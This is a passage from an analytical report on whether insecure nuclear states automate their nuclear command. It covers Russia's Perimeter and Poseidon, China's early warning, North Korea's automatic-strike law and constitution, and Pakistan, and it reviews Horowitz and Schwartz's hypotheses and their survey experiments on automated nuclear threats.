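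Golden Dome is therefore a weak threat to Russian or Chinese retaliation today. But new missiles and submarines take years to build, so planners in both countries have to prepare for what the system might become.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year and regular data exchanges, and barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

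Much of the verification had already stopped before the expiry. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. The expiry removed the legal limits and the agreed procedure for restarting inspections. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the arrangement largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal.

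The ceiling on warheads had made it harder to bombard mobile launchers. At 28 warheads per launcher, an attacker using its entire permitted force could have covered only 55. Both countries can now put more warheads on their existing missiles. One side may do so to make sure that enough survive an attack, and the other may interpret this as preparation for a first strike. Satellite images show how many silos there are but not how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check. Without that information, planners can more easily assume the worst, as Soviet intelligence did in the 1980s.

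### Why a secure state might still be afraid

The evidence favours Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Horowitz, who doubt that one major power could disarm another today. Nuclear weapons are easy to hide, and an attacker would have to succeed against almost all of them at the first attempt. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* records another optimistic argument, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough. But a state with a few dozen launchers, no submarines at sea and one or two command centres could be in real danger from technology that would pose little threat to Russia.

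A country can be secure without feeling secure, however. The president of the attacker with a 35% chance of sinking all ten submarines would almost certainly hold back, because there would be a 65% chance that at least one would survive and retaliate. The other country's leader, reading the same odds just as correctly, would see a 35% chance of losing every submarine and would still have good reason to want better protection.

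In practice, neither leader would know the odds. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system's results if they showed the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Chinese leaders could not count on the president's distrust, since they would not know what the system had found or how much the president believed it. Shanahan therefore argues that governments need to manage both where they deploy AI and how rivals perceive it.

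Leaders can also be unaware of a real threat to their nuclear forces. According to Winter-Levy, the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the US Navy became good at following Soviet submarines. Soviet leaders may not have known how exposed they were, in which case the danger could not have pushed them to automate anything.

Most of the optimists' case also assumes that defenders have time to react. New radar constellations and missile defences take years to build, and a rival can see them being built. A sudden advance in software would give much less warning. Lalwani said that very rapid AI progress could change the assessment, though she considered that scenario highly uncertain.

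## 2000s to today: what Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan have done

Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan each face a rival with better conventional weapons, and officials or military writers in all four have warned that this rival could threaten their nuclear forces. If doubt about being able to retaliate leads states to automate, the effect should be easiest to see in these four countries. Russia has kept a last-resort launch system in service, and China has built a faster warning system. North Korea has passed a law that calls for an automatic strike. Pakistan has warned the United Nations about the risks of AI in nuclear weapon systems.

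### Russia: Perimeter, preemption and Poseidon

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but Russian generals have talked about it. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system existed and was on combat duty. He said that if headquarters could not reach some of the launchers, Perimeter's own missiles could send them the launch order. His statement confirmed Soviet witnesses' accounts of these command rockets, but it did not resolve their disagreement over whether sensors could launch the rockets without a person.

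Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, told the military weekly *Zvezda* in 2018 that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had improved it. He gave no technical details, and he doubted that the system would achieve much, because by the time it acted Russia would have only the missiles that survived an American first strike.

Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that Perimeter "allegedly remains active" and probably relies on AI-driven software that combines sensor readings to warn of a nuclear strike. They infer this without inside access to the system. "AI-driven" may also mean very little here, because Soviet engineers in the 1970s could already write a rule that combined sensor readings by waiting for a flash, a shock wave and radiation together. Wehsener and colleagues believe that Perimeter generally operates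 with a human in the loop but might be capable of full automation.

Outsiders are unsure even about Russia's ordinary launch procedure. Wehsener and colleagues write that any two of the three briefcases held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff can activate Russia's automated command system. Arceneaux writes that all three officials must act together. Since researchers disagree about how many officials it takes to order a launch, their claims about the software inside Perimeter deserve caution.

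Yesin spoke just after the United States announced that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. He said that if such missiles returned to Europe, Russia would have to give up launch on warning and adopt a doctrine of preemption, striking first when it believed an attack was coming. Like the Pershing II in the 1980s, these missiles would leave Moscow very little warning.

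Other Russian strategists had already argued for preemption, in a debate that Alexander Velez-Green described in *The Unsettling View from Moscow* (2017). They worried that American precision weapons could destroy much of Russia's arsenal and that missile defences could then stop the rest. In December 2022 President Putin said that Russia might consider adopting what he called the American idea of a disarming strike. Russia's published policy has not adopted that idea, but Wehsener and colleagues note that it treats an attack on the nuclear command system as possible grounds for nuclear use.

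Yarynich thought Perimeter was meant to let leaders wait rather than strike first. Yesin's remarks suggest that having the system did not remove the temptation to preempt, at least for him.

Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, automates a different part of the process. Putin unveiled it in March 2018 with several other weapons, presenting them as Russia's answer to American missile defence and America's 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Poseidon travels underwater, where missile defences cannot intercept it. The Russian news agency TASS reported in January 2023 that Russia had produced the first set of Poseidons, and in October 2025 Putin announced a test with the reactor running.

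Horowitz and colleagues anticipated that a state might use uninhabited vehicles, including torpedoes that evade enemy defences by themselves, to protect its second-strike capability. They also warned that an enemy could hack such a vehicle or that its operators could lose control of it.

Poseidon is far too slow for a surprise attack, which makes it a weapon for retaliation. Even at 185 km/h, about the highest speed that analysts attribute to it, it would take 54 hours to travel 10,000 km, while a ballistic missile needs about half an hour. Software might therefore steer a nuclear warhead for more than two days in deep water, where commanders would struggle to contact it. A person would still have to order the launch, but could not count on changing the order later.

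On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of the Security Council, used Perimeter as a public threat. While trading insults online with President Trump, he told Trump to remember how dangerous the supposedly non-existent "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions", without specifying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played the matter down.

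Medvedev's post is a rare case in which a rival certainly heard about the system, so it offers a small test of whether hearing about it leads a rival to change its own command systems. Trump responded to the threat with submarines under ordinary human command and announced no change to American command systems. The test is limited because he was answering an insult from a politician who does not control the weapons, and because Perimeter itself had not changed.

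### China: the fear of missing an attack

In 2018 the researcher Lora Saalman reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Chinese experts she studied worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms such as Petrov's, which American and Russian accounts of nuclear warning tend to focus on. They feared that stealthy, fast or very precise American weapons could reach China's nuclear forces before anyone noticed. Wehsener and colleagues trace the fear of an undetected attack back to China's split with the Soviet Union, and expect it to make China especially likely to use AI in early warning.

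Setting a warning system to miss fewer real attacks can also make it give more false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack during a crisis is one in 1,000. At one setting, the system detects 90% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm during the crisis, so an alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. At a more sensitive setting, it detects 99% of attacks but has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so an alarm has only about a 2% chance of being real. Operators who fear a surprise attack might still choose the more sensitive setting, but they would then have to rely on something else, such as a second kind of sensor or a cautious commander, to reject most of its alarms.

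China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so to be able to retaliate, it must either survive an enemy's strike or detect it in time to launch before it lands. Chinese strategists can regard launch on warning as compatible with the promise, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress describe how China has moved towards launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. The 2020 report judged that China wanted to keep at least part of its force ready to do this. Later reports use a Chinese term, "early warning counterstrike", and describe exercises, new ground radars, infrared satellites and three large fields of missile silos. According to the December 2025 report, the satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds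 of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If that is right, Chinese leaders and crews would have about 26 minutes to respond to a missile with a 30-minute flight, and about 11 minutes to respond to a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight.

Some of this is easy to check. Independent analysts found the silo fields in commercial satellite photographs, and radars are too big to hide. Putin added further evidence in October 2019, when he said that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. But the claims about the force's readiness and the leaders' plans are judgments by the US government, which also uses the reports to argue for its own programmes.

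The way China has controlled its weapons makes it difficult to launch them within minutes. Arceneaux describes a highly centralised system in which the launch process aborts if any step fails verification. Crews store warheads apart from the missiles, and a political commissar releases them only on orders from the top. States usually adopt such arrangements because their leaders distrust the military. The same distrust makes predelegation unattractive, which may explain why China invested in faster warning instead. But a missile cannot launch before an attack arrives if its warhead is in a storage depot. A lasting move to launch on warning would require China to keep warheads on some missiles in peacetime, so doing that would be stronger evidence of such a move than building more radars.

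Much less is known about China's use of AI. Wehsener and colleagues list Chinese companies' satellites with chips that analyse images in orbit, military research on finding patterns in satellite data, and work on missile guidance. They think these techniques could be adopted for nuclear warning. They also mention a closed network that missile brigades call "automated command and control", but describe it as a means of rapid communication that helps gather intelligence for commanders. These examples show research and interest, but not that China has given machine learning a role in judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. In 2024, China agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

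Early warning is one part of China's much larger effort to protect its ability to retaliate, which also includes older methods such as building more warheads and silos. By the Pentagon's estimates, its stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and it has built more than 300 new silos. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would need 600 warheads for those alone, even if some silos were empty. China also has mobile launchers and missile submarines.

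### North Korea: an order written into law

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on when the country would use nuclear weapons. Under it, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". As Smith (2022) reported in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, Kim cited South Korea's Kill Chain by name when he explained what had prompted the law. Kill Chain is a plan for preemptive strikes on North Korean missiles, and possibly on the leadership, if an attack looks imminent. South Korea's new president was spending heavily on stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles that could carry it out. In 2017 American planners had also updated plans for a decapitation strike, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward.

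Few cases of competitive cueing include such a clear statement of motive. In this one, a leader named his rival's plan as he announced his own policy, which addressed the weakness the plan would exploit. He may also have wanted an excuse for weapons he intended to build anyway.

The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. People can carry out such a plan, although the word "automatically" has led many to imagine a machine. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Smith that he expected North Korea to rely on organisational steps. For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in a conflict, which would release the weapons. Panda thought a technical system like Perimeter unlikely for the time being.

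The law also gave Kim a "state nuclear forces command organisation", whose members he appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions to use nuclear weapons. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* points out that the 2013 version had no such body. If Kim died, the organisation could presumably act for him. State media have since described a management system for nuclear weapons called *Haekbangashoe*, or "nuclear trigger", without explaining which of its functions are automatic.

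In May 2026, Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* repeated a *Telegraph* story that North Korea's constitution now required a nuclear strike if anyone assassinated Kim. That month the Czech news site Lidovky.cz, in *Pokud Kima zabijí, udeříme jadernými zbraněmi, hrozí KLDR*, quoted the sentence about an automatic strike as part of the revised constitution.

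That sentence comes from the 2022 law. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026) attributes it to Article 3 of the law on nuclear policy, but also claims that the new constitution takes humans out of the decision. Article 3 of the constitution concerns citizenship, according to Pyongyang Examiner's unofficial translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*.

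Article 89 of North Korea's constitution deals with nuclear command. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) compares it with the 2023 text. The older version gave Kim command of all the armed forces. The new one adds that he commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority" over their use to the state nuclear command organisation. This permits predelegation, but it does not require a strike or mention an automatic one.

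The first reports on North Korea's revised constitution relied on a copy that South Korea's government had obtained. North Korea posted the full text online in November 2026 (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). A South Korean newspaper found the posted text consistent with the South Korean government's copy, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole 2026).

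Specialists disagree about how much Article 89 changes. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges it "highly probable" that nothing has changed in practice, because plans for passing on authority had most likely existed for years and the 2022 law already reflected them. The 2022 wording supports 38 North, since a strike after Kim's death would require someone else to have the authority to order it. Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul, offers a more alarming reading in Kwon's *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (2026), saying that a nuclear response could proceed automatically even if Kim could not make a decision. But if Kim had already delegated the authority, a group of officers could carry out that response without an automated system.

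Many reports also linked the amendment to attacks on other leaders. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and an Israeli strike killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. North Korea's parliament adopted the constitution about three weeks later. In *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin calls the changes a likely response to both events. Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea, described Iran as a "wake-up call" in the interview that Lidovky.cz relayed, but added that the policy may already have existed unofficially.

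The link is plausible, but the analysts inferred it. Article 89 mentions neither man, and none of these reports quotes a North Korean official citing their fate as the reason. 38 North believes that the document combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so the adoption date does not show when the article was written. The automatic clause predates both events by more than three years, so neither can explain it. At most, they could have led Kim to give an existing plan more prominence.

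La Nouvelle Tribune notes that South Korea's intelligence service did not say whether North Korea had, or was developing, a technical system to trigger a nuclear launch. Kim has told his party to apply AI to national defence, but that instruction is broad, covering uses from drones to hacking.

North Korea has built more weapons and made them harder to find. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) cites estimates of 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Kim has prioritized mobility and survival, and that dispersing the weapons may have increased the need to delegate launch authority, because launchers hidden in remote areas could lose contact with the capital.

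More warheads alone would not solve Kim's problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he has 60 warheads, a third would survive a first strike, and there is a 40% chance that someone with authority would be alive and able to order retaliation. He would retaliate with 8 warheads on average. Doubling the arsenal would raise the average to 16 but still leave a 60% chance of no retaliation. Delegation that doubled the chance of an order to 80% would also raise the average to 16, and would cut the chance of no retaliation to 20%.

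Delegating the ability to launch is also dangerous. Arceneaux expects that early in a crisis Kim would give officers this ability, and finds no evidence that North Korean weapons have technical locks against unauthorised use. If a broken cable cut an officer off from Pyongyang, he or she might conclude that Kim was dead. A dead hand system could make the same error, but an officer could at least look for other evidence.

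### Pakistan: expectation without evidence

There is no evidence in the record that Pakistan has automated its nuclear command system. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, report that Pakistan has told the UN General Assembly that AI in nuclear weapon systems could cause miscalculation and accidents. They argue that competition with India nonetheless pushes Pakistan towards automation, and claim that all nine nuclear-armed states are building faster systems, but they cite no Pakistani programme, purchase or official statement to support this.

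The pressure they describe is real. During the fighting of May 2025, India used an AI targeting system that, according to an Indian officer, was 94% accurate. Nazir and Imtiaz calculate that about one strike in 17 could therefore hit the wrong target, which would be very dangerous if that target was a nuclear-capable missile. In the same conflict, someone circulated a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Warning software that used social media data would have had to identify the recording as fake.

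A missile from India could reach Pakistan in less than ten minutes. That could push Pakistan toward automation, because its leaders would have so little time to respond, or away from it, because launching on a warning they had so little time to check would be reckless.

Pakistan's known responses to India have been new missiles rather than automated command and control. It has tested Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile intended to stop an Indian ground offensive. In January 2017 it tested a cruise missile for submarines and a ballistic missile, Ababeel, that can carry several warheads. The military said Ababeel would help Pakistan's missiles survive as missile defence grows in the region.

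Distrust of foreign technology could slow automation in Pakistan, even if India gave it a strong reason to automate. Arceneaux recounts that the United States offered Pakistan permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. Pakistan refused, fearing that the Americans would hide something inside that could disable its weapons. It built its own version, which commanders may be able to bypass in a crisis. Pakistan would probably have similar worries about foreign software.

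### Threat, imitation or neither

| State | Cue that officials or military writers name | Automated or declared | Other remedies | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | American missile defence, precision weapons and missiles in Europe | Perimeter kept in service; self-steering torpedo | Large and varied arsenal; debate on preemption | Inheritance for Perimeter, threat for Poseidon |
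| China | Undetected attack by advanced American weapons | Faster warning; AI research | More warheads, silos, mobile missiles and submarines | Threat, perhaps with some imitation |
| North Korea | South Korea's Kill Chain | Legal order for an automatic strike; no known machine | More warheads, mobility and delegation | Threat |
| Pakistan | Indian ground forces and missile defence | No known automation of nuclear command | Short-range, multiple-warhead and submarine missiles | Threat, but without automation |

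Keeping Perimeter is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because Russia inherited the system and maintaining a working system takes much less pressure than building one. New American capabilities may have persuaded Moscow to keep or improve it, but neither Karakayev nor Yesin gave the reasons for any upgrade. Poseidon has a stated cause and a clear purpose, but it automates the delivery of a weapon and leaves the launch decision to people.

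Evidence that any of the four imitated a rival is harder to find. Putin talked about borrowing the American idea of preemption, but that is not automation. None of the four governments has publicly justified automating its nuclear command by pointing to a rival's automation. They have good reasons to keep quiet, so imitation may still have played a part, but their public statements don't show that an AI race is already driving their command systems.

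China is the hardest case to classify. It has roughly tripled its arsenal and continued to expand its warning network. If it were responding only to a threat, its interest in faster warning should have faded as it found other remedies, such as a larger arsenal. Its leaders may still doubt that enough weapons would survive an attack, particularly if they expect American sensors and missile defences to improve. They may also have decided that a major nuclear power should have the kind of warning system the United States and Russia have had for decades. The new silos fit either explanation, because they give an attacker more targets to hit, but each silo is fixed, so its missile is safest if launched before an incoming warhead arrives.

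## 2018 to today: the link between insecurity and automation, stated and tested

Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan all worry about a stronger rival, yet they have made different choices about automation. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and his colleagues proposed a general rule that might explain such choices. They argued that the more a state fears for its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will accept from automation. They discussed a draft of their paper in January 2018 and published the paper in 2019. Horowitz has since added a theory of how trust in a technology changes over time. He and Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University have also run experiments on automated nuclear threats, which point to a motive for automating that even a secure state could have.

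### Why insecurity should make risk acceptable

Automating any nuclear force adds some risk of an accident, but it helps a vulnerable force far more than a secure one. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect secure states to keep the systems they have and insecure states to be more willing to risk automation.

They predict four forms of riskier automation, though a state need not adopt them all at once. It might automate more of its early warning to respond faster, or adopt a launch posture in which fewer steps require a person. It might let a missile or torpedo choose some of its own targets. It might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines, which can stay on patrol for longer.

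An uncrewed bomber could stay in the air longer than a crewed one, so it would spend less time on a runway where an enemy could destroy it. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 hours by 2019 and could stay up for days with refuelling. But an uncrewed bomber has nobody aboard to disable a weapon or take over if hackers interfere with the controls. Engineers could program it to fly home if it lost contact, though such measures sometimes fail. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology.

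The hypothesis applies only to risky automation. Horowitz and colleagues also describe uses that could make any state safer, such as drones that relay messages when satellites fail, or networks that repair themselves after an attack. A secure state could therefore automate a great deal without contradicting the hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to judge how dangerous each country's automated systems are, which is much harder than counting them.

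The paper also allows that a state whose forces are safe might automate to gain an advantage in a crisis. It describes this as less likely, but Schwartz and Horowitz later designed their experiments around it.

### How trust changes the calculation

A government that is willing to accept some risk still has to estimate how large the risk is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that its estimate will probably depend on how long people have lived with the technology. He divides this time into three periods:

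- In the automation bias period, people believe that the technology works better than it does.
- In the trust gap period, the technology has improved, but people who remember its early failures believe that it works worse than it does.
- In the calibrated period, experience has brought their expectations into line with its performance.

Psychologists have observed both mistakes. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully accurate indicators. Other researchers, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, found that people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better. People also lost confidence faster in an algorithm that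 made a mistake than in a human who did.

Armies can make the second mistake too. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Horowitz cites research suggesting that this probably hurt their army's performance.

He thinks AI is most likely to cause nuclear danger in the automation bias period. An overconfident government might then rely too much on an algorithm for early warning, or take risks in a crisis because it believes software has located its rival's weapons. In the trust gap period, a government might reject software that would have exposed a false alarm.

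An example with invented figures shows how trust and insecurity could combine. Two states consider the same automated launch system, which has a 0.1% chance each year of launching by mistake. It would reduce the insecure state's annual risk of a disarming attack by 0.3 percentage points, and the secure state's by 0.01 points. Each state considers a mistaken launch and a disarming attack equally bad, so it adopts the system if the reduction in attack risk is greater than what it believes the risk of a mistaken launch to be.

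| Period | Perceived annual risk of a mistaken launch | Insecure state (benefit 0.3 points) | Secure state (benefit 0.01 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.005% | Adopts | Adopts |
| Trust gap | 0.5% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Calibrated | 0.1% | Adopts | Refuses |

The two states differ in the way the 2019 hypothesis predicts only when both judge the risk correctly. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the government of a secure state that automates may be overconfident, and the government of an insecure state that does not automate may distrust a system that would have worked well for it.

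Nuclear warning systems may never be fully calibrated, because they have never faced a real nuclear attack. Operators can learn from peacetime experience how often a system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack. Horowitz and colleagues worry that years of good peacetime performance could lull leaders into trusting a system in a crisis, although that record would be weak evidence of how it would perform in one.

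The periods may also overlap or repeat. Horowitz presents the sequence as a simplified model and notes that some products, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of inflated expectations. An early accident could turn a bureaucracy against a technology it had begun to adopt. Political leaders might push for AI while their officers still distrusted it, so one government could be in two periods at once.

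The danger also depends on how fast the technology improves. If progress is slow, militaries will probably decide the systems are not ready. If it is fast, engineers may fix many of the faults before they can do harm. Horowitz sees the greatest danger in between, when an algorithm is impressive enough for a military to deploy but still has serious safety problems.

### Why a frightened state might still refuse

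Leaders usually want to keep their options open in a crisis, and a leader who has handed the launch decision to a machine can no longer control escalation. Horowitz gives this as a reason to doubt predictions of dangerous automation. It is a strong reason to doubt that a leader would adopt a system that is always on and could launch while he is alive and able to decide. It is a weaker reason to doubt that he would adopt automated warning, which leaves the decision to a person. It is also weaker for a system that he switches on in a crisis and that acts only if he is dead or cut off, because he would then have no other way to retaliate.

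Militaries also want weapons that work, and they find AI hard to test. According to Horowitz, a key obstacle to the American armed forces' adoption of AI is their fear that they could not fully validate it in critical systems. Even extensive testing can miss ordinary conditions. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line.

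Horowitz distinguishes algorithms from the computer networks that militaries already rely on despite knowing that hackers can break into them. He argues that such a network may work well until somebody attacks it, while an algorithm can also fail because its training data were inadequate or because someone used it for the wrong task. He accepts that a military in real fear of decapitation might, in theory, consider fully automating its early warning, but he thinks this unlikely in practice because militaries increasingly understand the weaknesses of algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the period of automation bias he describes, in which people overlook those weaknesses.

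The testing objection applies mainly to machine learning. Engineers can check hand-written rules more easily than learned models, and a dead hand system can use a short list of such rules. A state that distrusted modern AI could still build something like Perimeter.

An insecure state could also spend money on protection other than automation. In a footnote, Horowitz raises the possibility that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles would reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. Software is probably much cheaper than a fleet of submarines, but it cannot stop an attack from destroying a missile in its silo. Predelegating launch authority to officers would be a cheap way to protect against decapitation, so a state that still prefers a machine may have doubts about its officers.

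### Insecurity or distrust of soldiers

Autocratic governments are more likely to have such doubts. Some promote officers for loyalty rather than skill, to keep anyone from gaining enough power to stage a coup. Horowitz argues that AI could reduce an autocrat's dependence on soldiers who might disobey an order to use nuclear weapons, and reduce the number of people needed to carry out a launch. Horowitz therefore expects autocracies to accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces than democracies would, for reasons unrelated to any foreign threat.

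An autocrat who is unwilling to share his authority with other people might be just as unwilling to share it with a computer. Horowitz accepts that autocrats may be sceptical of AI at first for this reason, but thinks distrust of their own people could eventually lead them to embrace it. Software increases the ruler's control if it carries his order straight to the missiles, although he then has to trust the people who write and maintain it. If it could launch without his order, it reduces his control for as long as he is alive.

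The effects of regime type and insecurity are difficult to separate because autocracies are often the insecure states. Russia, China and North Korea are autocracies that fear a stronger rival, while the United States, Britain and France are democracies with missile submarines at sea. India and Israel would be more informative cases because they are democracies with small arsenals. They should be tempted by risky automation if insecurity matters most, but resist it if regime type does.

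The timing of automation would also help show why a government chose it. A government that automates because it distrusts its officers would likely do so after coup attempts or purges, concentrate on the steps at which an officer could refuse an order, and continue even after its missiles are safe from a first strike.

Horowitz finds it difficult to support even a modest claim about what better algorithms will do to nuclear stability with evidence. He considers the link between a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate and its use of automation an open empirical question. He also co-wrote the 2019 paper and the experimental research, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

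### Testing an automated threat

Nuclear threats often lack credibility because carrying them out against another nuclear power could be suicidal. A computer does not take that risk into account unless someone programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, therefore predicted that people would find a nuclear threat more believable, and be more willing to give in to it, if a machine would carry it out.

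They tested this with a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch the weapon. In the other, AI would launch it automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. In the automated version, they have also confirmed that the system is on.

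Each member of the public read one of the two versions. Because few members of parliament (MPs) took part, each MP read both, in random order.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
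| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first public survey, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying him. For the second survey and the survey of MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might allow an override. This made the two versions more alike, which may be why automation no longer had a significant effect on the public's support for defying the threat.

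The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them less willing to defy Putin even though they thought he was about equally likely to carry out either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

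If automation had no effect, a difference as large as the one among MPs would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But nine points in a group of 117 is only about ten people. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs also read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Changing this to an explicit nuclear threat raised their opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18. The explicit threat also raised their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by 3.6 percentage points, while automation added only 0.6. Stating the threat clearly would therefore have done more to intimidate these MPs than automating it.

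Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to have drawbacks for Russia too, by making the British public more fearful of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. In the first survey, the automated threat did not affect these attitudes significantly more than the human one. They think this may be because either threat alone left the public very worried about Russia and opposed to disarmament.

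Participants in the experiments took the position of a state facing an automated threat. The results show what a state might gain by making such a threat, but they do not test whether insecure governments are more likely to automate. To test the 2019 hypothesis directly, researchers would ask officials to choose systems for their own country under different assumptions about how vulnerable its forces were.

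### A motive that secure states could share

A state with submarines that nobody can find has little defensive need for a dead hand system, but it may still have trouble convincing a rival that it would start a nuclear war over a small country. Automation could make that threat more believable, so a state might want it for coercion even if it did not fear a first strike.

Building more submarines would not remove this motive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend stronger second-strike forces to reduce the temptation to automate, but limit the claim to states whose reasons for automating are defensive. They think most leaders would refuse to automate a launch, whatever the reason. The most likely exception is a leader who is losing a conventional war and is willing to gamble.

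Coercion would also require a more dangerous machine. By Yarynich's account, Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, while the system in the experiment would launch after detecting a conventional missile or a strike aircraft. These are much more common than nuclear explosions and easier to misidentify, so a NATO training flight might set the system off.

### What a rival can see

An automated threat works only if the rival believes in it. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state that gave up control of its weapons but could not prove it would only make a crisis more dangerous. It would be like a driver in Kahn's game of chicken who gave up steering but could not throw the wheel out of the window for the other driver to see. The state would have less room to manoeuvre, and its rival would have no added reason to back down.

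The state could publish its software, but that might show an enemy how to defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a demonstration could make the claim more credible. A test might prove that a missile can launch automatically, but not that nobody had kept a way to stop it or that the state had left the system running afterwards.

If automated threats work, a state can try to gain the advantage by claiming to have a system it never built, since the claim is hard to check. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has automated its launch system. Suppose also that a state with such a system would always announce it, and a state without one would falsely announce it 30% of the time. After an announcement, the chance that the system exists is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27%. If only 5% of states without a system would bluff, the chance is about 69%. Automated threats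 are therefore partly self-limiting, because the more effective they are, the more states will bluff and the less anyone should believe them.

A rival can look for other evidence, such as intercepted messages or reports from spies. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the rival to believe the claim more readily if the stakes are high, or if the government making it is known to distrust its own military. Recent progress in AI also makes the claim sound technically plausible, which helps a bluffing government as much as an honest one. If a government were caught lying, its later claims would be less credible.

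They argue that even a reasonable chance that the system exists might make a rival consider backing down. Their experiments did not test this, since participants in the automated condition read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, the nine-point difference among MPs would fall to about 2.5 points when they put the chance that the system was real at 27%.

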